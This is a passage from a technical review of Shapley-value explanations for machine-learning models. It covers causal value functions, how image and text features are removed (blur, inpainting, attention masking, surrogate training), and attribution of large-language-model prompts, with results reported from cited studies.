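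RelShap can also save time. If age determines life stage, the coalitions {age} and {age, life stage} have the same value, so the program needs to compute it only once. With three features, one such rule reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate from eight to six. Across nine datasets, reusing values consistently reduced the running time of two of the algorithms and had a more variable effect on that of Kernel SHAP.

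The evidence that RelShap's explanations are better is weaker. In the artificial loan test described earlier, the model misbehaved only on inputs that contradicted a known rule, so a method that never creates such inputs was bound to pass. Lee and colleagues had no correct answers to check the explanations against on their real datasets, and they leave a user study to future work.

### When the assumptions are wrong

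Asymmetric values require at least a partial causal order. Causal values also require the analyst to specify, for each group of unordered features, whether hidden common causes explain their dependence. The *shapr* package implements both methods and takes this information as input from the user.

Users cannot detect a wrong causal relation from the output, because the values still add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. In the lending example, reversing the causal arrow lowers education's causal value from 1.5 to 0.75 and its asymmetric value from 2 to 0.5. Frye, Rowat and Feige advise users to have a domain expert verify every causal relation they include.

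*Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the causal diagram from the data instead. Frye, Rowat and Feige point out that algorithms for this vary widely in accuracy. *Causal SHAP* gives zero attribution to any feature without a path to the target in the diagram, so if one arrow is missing, a feature that the model relies on could get zero.

Even with a correct causal diagram, the data sometimes cannot determine what an intervention would do when there are hidden common causes. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) proves that analysts need to check this only for the $d$ interventions on single features, not for all $2^d$ coalitions. The paper also speeds up the calculation by grouping coalitions that must have the same value, for example when one feature blocks every path from the others to the outcome. This helps with real-world outcomes that most features affect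 only indirectly. A model that uses all its inputs directly has no blocked paths, so every coalition still needs its own calculation.

A list of functional relations can include a false rule, which treats a coincidence in the data as a constraint, or omit a real one, which allows contradictory feature values. By default, RelShap's search considers at most two determining features, so it can find a column that is the ratio of two others but would normally miss one that is the sum of three.

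### Explaining the world and the model together

A causal Shapley value depends on both the model and the causal diagram, so the model's weights cannot be read from the value alone. The lender's score $x_1+2x_2$ gave education and income 1.5 each because education raises income. If the features were independent, the score $1.5x_1+1.5x_2$ would give the same values. From these values alone, an auditor cannot tell whether the lender gives education a weight of 1 or 1.5. Splitting the values into direct and indirect effects recovers education's weight of 1 but not income's weight of 2, because income's direct effect is 1.5.

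Shapley values can also mislead people who want to learn about the world. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), a measurement depends on both diabetes and a second feature, which has no effect on diabetes. High values of the second feature get negative attributions because they could also explain a high measurement. The model is right to use the feature this way, but a patient might conclude that the feature protects against diabetes. Preventing this mistake requires a causal diagram that includes the disease as well as the model's inputs.

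*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) recommends choosing between a model-specific and a causal explanation before computing anything. An analyst who needs both can report marginal values beside the causal ones. For the lender's applicant, education has a marginal value of 1 and a causal value of 1.5, so a third of its causal value comes from its assumed effect on income.

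## Removing parts of images and text

The methods in the previous section need features that mean the same thing in every input, such as income or tumour stage. A pixel may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, and the fifth word of a sentence can be almost anything. People who explain image and text models therefore use simpler ways to remove part of an input, most of which correspond to a value function from the first section.

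| What replaces the absent part | Value function |
|---|---|
| Black, grey or a fixed "mask" token | Baseline |
| A blurred copy of the image | Baseline, with a different reference for each image |
| The same part of another example | Marginal |
| Content from a generative model | Approximately conditional, if averaged over many fills |
| Nothing (deleted words or masked attention) | None of the three, without special training |

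Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image models, allow parts of an input to be removed by masking attention. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or patches of an image, and repeatedly updates each token with a weighted average of information from the others. Masking a token sets its weight to zero, so the other tokens receive no information from it. As with surrogate models, training on many incomplete inputs makes the output for such an input approximate the conditional value function, however the missing parts are marked.

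### Spliced digits

Frye and colleagues explained a network that classified black-and-white images of handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. The two rules gave very different maps of the same predictions. The conditional maps, which they had to estimate, clearly showed the pen strokes and a few important blank regions. The marginal maps were fainter and spread over the whole area of the digit. A blank pixel can matter because ink there might turn a 3 into an 8.

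They also plotted a pixel's average contribution against the number of pixels already known. Averaged over all pixels and all coalitions of $k$ pixels, this contribution is the rise in the average $v(S)$ as coalitions grow from $k$ to $k+1$ pixels. The plot therefore shows how many pixels it takes for the model's output to become informative. Under the marginal rule, most of the rise came from very large coalitions. This rule splices images together, such as a 3 and a 7, and the network can classify the result sensibly only when nearly all the pixels come from one of them. Under the conditional rule, far fewer pixels were enough, because a few pixels of a stroke narrow down what the rest of the image can be.

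A map that shows the strokes looks right to people, but nobody knows the correct attribution for each pixel. The plot is better evidence against splicing, because it shows that marginal values for images depend mostly on what a pixel adds to an almost complete picture.

### Grey, blurred and generated pixels

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) tested how thoroughly different fillings remove an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and used a classifier to identify the species.

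| Filling | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting uses a generative model to continue the surrounding scene into the hole. Noise removed even more of the evidence, but it left an image unlike any photograph. Grey and blurred fillings keep the bird's outline, and blurring also keeps its colours. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred whole images, the correct class, one of 1,000, still had an average probability of 0.32. With a fully blurred baseline, Shapley values would divide only the probability above what the blurred image receives, so whatever the model recognises in the blur would get no credit.

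A classifier can also mistake a partly greyed image for something else. Agarwal and Nguyen examined LIME, which, like Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for images with random segments removed. The classifier labelled about a fifth of 100,000 partly greyed images as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a hen-of-the-woods mushroom. When the segments were inpainted instead, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes. In one photograph of a freight car, greying out the background lowered the predicted probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still visible.

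Inpainting made LIME's maps more consistent between random seeds, but only slightly more accurate. The error in locating objects fell from 28.05% to 26.55%. In a deletion test like the one Yeh and colleagues ran on ImageNet, the score fell from 0.1355 to 0.1171 (lower is better). The test blacked out the removed pixels instead of inpainting them, so its design didn't favour the new method.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) had earlier justified generative filling in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. They use the conditional value function for an image with a missing region. They search for the smallest region that keeps the classifier confident when a generative model fills in the rest of the image, and do not compute Shapley values.

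Chang and colleagues' results depended on the test. In one test, they cropped the image to the region found, and the score was lower, which is better, when the crop was small and the classifier still recognised it. The strongest generative model scored −0.021, and filling with the average colour scored 0.836. But when they compared the regions with boxes that people had drawn around the objects, the same generative model had an error rate of 57.0%, against 53.1% for the average colour and 46.9% for guessing a box in the centre. They point out that a few informative pixels needn't fill a box around the whole object.

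### When the filler restores the evidence

A generative model can put back what the analyst removed. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in an image and used an inpainter to fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks there. They attribute this to the task, because the inpainter had learned to fill holes in scenes, not to generate scenes around objects. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) shows an image that a generative model produced from only four blocks of 4×4 pixels. Chang and colleagues' search is especially prone to this problem because it favors any small region from which the generative model can rebuild the object.

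Suppose a classifier returns 1 if it detects a beak and 0 otherwise, and ignores feathers. The filler generates a beak in some of its images when only the feathers are known, but never when neither part is known.

| | Filler adds a beak 80% of the time | Filler adds a beak 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $v(\emptyset)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $v(\{\text{beak}\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| $v(\{\text{feathers}\})$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
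| $v(\{\text{beak, feathers}\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of beak | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of feathers | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The classifier and the photograph are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the filler. Restoring a beak can be correct. If 80% of real photographs with such feathers also show a beak, the first column contains the exact conditional values. But nobody knows the true share, and an inpainter that returns a single image gives no average. Repeating the calculation with a second filler would at least show how much the attributions depend on the choice of filler.

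In *Manifold-Based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) relied even more heavily on a generator. They trained one, StyleGAN2, to produce radar images from a short list of hidden numbers, and trained a second network to recover those numbers from an image. They then computed Shapley values for the hidden numbers and passed each value on to the pixels according to how strongly each pixel responds to that number. Finally, they mixed the resulting map with ordinary pixel-level Shapley values.

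Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts the effect of perturbing the image. The mixture scored 0.000071, compared with 0.0009 for ordinary Shapley values. Grad-CAM, an older method based on gradients, scored 0.0000035 in the same table, although Hu and colleagues call the mixture's result the best. People rated the mixed maps 5.95 out of 10 and the ordinary ones 5.70. The pixel map isn't a set of Shapley values for pixels, because no pixel is ever absent in the game on hidden numbers. The division among pixels comes from the generator's gradients instead. The ordinary values in the mixture also bring back the assumption that pixels are independent.

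### Training on incomplete images

The surrogate models described earlier don't generate pixels. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained one on partly masked images. They then ran Kernel SHAP twice, once with zeros in place of the absent regions and once with the surrogate, so that only the value function differed. To score the attribution maps, they removed or kept the most important regions of 1,000 images and measured how often the prediction matched the original, averaging over different shares of the image removed or kept.

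| | CIFAR-10, removed (lower is better) | CIFAR-10, kept (higher is better) | Imagenette, removed | Imagenette, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Kernel SHAP, surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

The surrogate improved all four scores. It had some advantage, because the network used to score the maps had also been trained on masked images. FastSHAP is another network, which outputs all the Shapley values at once. Its training uses Kernel SHAP's regression, but fits one network to many images instead of solving a new regression for each. After about two and a half hours of training, it explained 1,000 Imagenette images in under three seconds, while Kernel SHAP with the surrogate took almost ten hours. Both methods estimate the same Shapley values, so the gaps between the last two rows come from estimation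 error.

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) compared ways of removing patches from transformers that divide an image into 196 patches. The researchers removed random patches and measured how far the predictions moved from those for the full image. Most methods worked well when less than a quarter of the patches were missing. When more were missing, the predictions of models without extra training moved further from the originals, whether the researchers masked attention, inserted zeros or pasted in patches from other images. Fine-tuning on incomplete images largely corrected this, and masking attention then worked about as well as inserting zeros.

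Covert and colleagues used the fine-tuned classifier to train an explainer similar to FastSHAP. On X-rays, deleting patches in the explainer's order of importance gave a score of 0.307 (lower is better), compared with 0.537 for the best rival method and 0.847 for a random order. They estimate that Kernel SHAP would need about 120,000 model runs per image to match the explainer's accuracy.

One of their checks revealed a way for removed patches to leak information. They deleted the most important patches from every image and trained a new classifier on what was left. Several rival methods seemed better than their explainer at finding important patches, probably because the explainer had removed the whole object and the new classifier could recognize it from the shape of the hole. When they retrained the classifier without each patch's position, their explainer did best for small numbers of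 deleted patches. The random coalitions in a Shapley calculation don't have this problem, because their holes don't follow the object's outline.

### Removing words

Deleting a word can leave a sentence that nobody would write. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) shows why this matters, using a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain the prediction for a word such as "wonderful", an analyst replaces it with a mask token and compares the outputs. The mask token never appeared in training, so the output for it, like outputs for other inputs far from the training data, depends partly on the network's random starting weights. The importance assigned to "wonderful" therefore also depends partly on those weights, which readers don't expect.

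They compared five ways of removing words from the input of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from before 2020, fine-tuned as classifiers. For each model and dataset, they trained ten copies, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least with attention masks and mask tokens. Deleting words lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than attention masking for RoBERTa on a sentiment dataset, and replacing the words' internal representations with zeros lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens for BERT. Replacing the removed words with ones suggested by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

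Filling should in theory have done best, because the exact conditional rule gives the best possible predictions when the classifier is optimal. Either the suggested words were a poor sample from the conditional distribution, or the classifier was far from optimal.

Hase and colleagues recommend adding incomplete texts to the training data. They paired every training text with a copy that had the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete ones by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Unlike surrogates, these classifiers learn from the true labels, so their outputs for incomplete texts estimate the probability of the label given the remaining words. But they are new models, so explaining one doesn't explain a classifier already in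 use.

The training also changed how explanations scored. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that would keep the classifier confident. The ordinary classifier was 1.5 points more confident with the best sets than with the full text, but the retrained one was 15.4 points less confident. Apparently, a random search can easily find a few scattered words that make an ordinary classifier more confident.

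### Replacement words that carry their own evidence

Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, studied Shapley values computed by replacing words with random ones or with ones that fit the context. In one example, a BERT classifier labels the review "plot is fun but confusing" negative. Lu's reference ranking, the best-scoring of several that researchers proposed, puts "confusing" first, "plot" second and "fun" last. Both replacement methods usually placed "confusing" and "fun" at the extremes, but the ranks of "plot" and "but" were often wrong and changed with the number of samples.

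Some of these errors come from the replacement words. When "plot" and "confusing" are absent, a language model might fill the gaps to give "practice is fun but brief", which the classifier gives a 51% probability of being negative. Putting "plot" back lowers the probability to 3%, so "plot" seems to make the review more positive, but much of that drop comes from removing "practice".

Lu's remedy gives less weight to replacement words that by themselves point to a particular label. It multiplies the output without the explained word by a number $H$ between 0 and 1. $H$ is 1 when the replacement word gives no information about the label. This improved the scores for both replacement methods on all five datasets with BERT. But it breaks the axioms, because a word with no effect can get a nonzero contribution when it should get zero. For example, if the output is 0.9 with or without the word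 and $H$ is 0.5, the word's contribution is $0.9-0.5\times0.9=0.45$.

Random replacements scored higher than realistic, context-based ones on three of the five datasets, although the context-based ones improved considerably when Lu first trained the language model on text from the same datasets. On film reviews, both methods' word rankings correlated only weakly with a human researcher's (rank correlations of 0.10 and 0.12). This doesn't show that the attributions are wrong, because the human ranking was no better than the methods' at predicting the effect of removing words.

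### Prompts for large language models

For a long prompt, the players are often sentences or other segments. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) deletes the absent segments and sends the rest to the model. A coalition's value is the similarity between the resulting answer and the answer to the full prompt, and the empty coalition is an empty string. This game has no distribution of replacement text, so it is neither marginal nor conditional.

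A separate problem is that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same coalition can score differently from run to run. The Shapley formula uses each intermediate coalition's value once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With two segments, suppose the coalition containing only the first scores 0.8 on one run and 0.6 on another. If the formula uses both scores, they don't cancel, and the attributions add up to 0.1 too much or too little. Naudot and colleagues correct the total by storing one answer per coalition and reusing it. The attributions can still change if someone repeats the whole calculation with new answers.

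They also offer a version that needs fewer answers because it varies only a few neighbouring segments at a time and keeps all the others. With 20 segments and windows of five, it needs at most 512 answers instead of about a million. But the attributions may not add up to the right total, and it never tests a prompt with most of its segments missing.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when one token, instead of being deleted, could be anything in the model's vocabulary. This is closer to the conditional rule, but it considers one token at a time, so it doesn't give Shapley values. *TokenShapley* (2025) does use coalitions to find which tokens in a source text led to each token of an answer, for example when a search engine answers from news pages.

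Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, study models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Such a model may call a banana yellow when the picture shows one of another colour. They mask the attention of absent question tokens and groups of image patches, but always keep the instructions and formatting. If $p_{\text{text}}$ is the model's distribution over the answers when it gets only the text, and $p_S$ its distribution given coalition $S$, the value function is

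$$v(S)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_\emptyset)-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_S).$$

A part gets a positive Shapley value if it moves the answer towards the one the model would give without the image. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combine these values into a score for each question. Across nine models, accuracy was 96% for the lowest-scoring tenth of answers and 15% for the highest-scoring tenth.

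This is a useful warning sign for wrong answers, but it doesn't test the attributions to individual tokens. The Shapley values add up to $v(N)$, which is high when the final answer is close to the text-only one. If a benchmark's pictures contradict common knowledge, as the bananas do, an answer close to the text-only one will usually be wrong, however $v(N)$ is divided among the tokens.

The nine models had no extra training to handle masked inputs. Kernel SHAP's weights favour very small and very large coalitions, so many runs hid almost the entire question and image. Covert and colleagues found that removal without such training worked worst when most of an image was missing, but they tested much smaller models. The comparisons by Hase and colleagues and by Lu also used small classifiers, so it is unclear how much the removal method changes the rankings for today's large language models.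 If the model allows both deletion and attention masking, anyone explaining an important answer could compute the attributions each way and report which segments rank highly under both.
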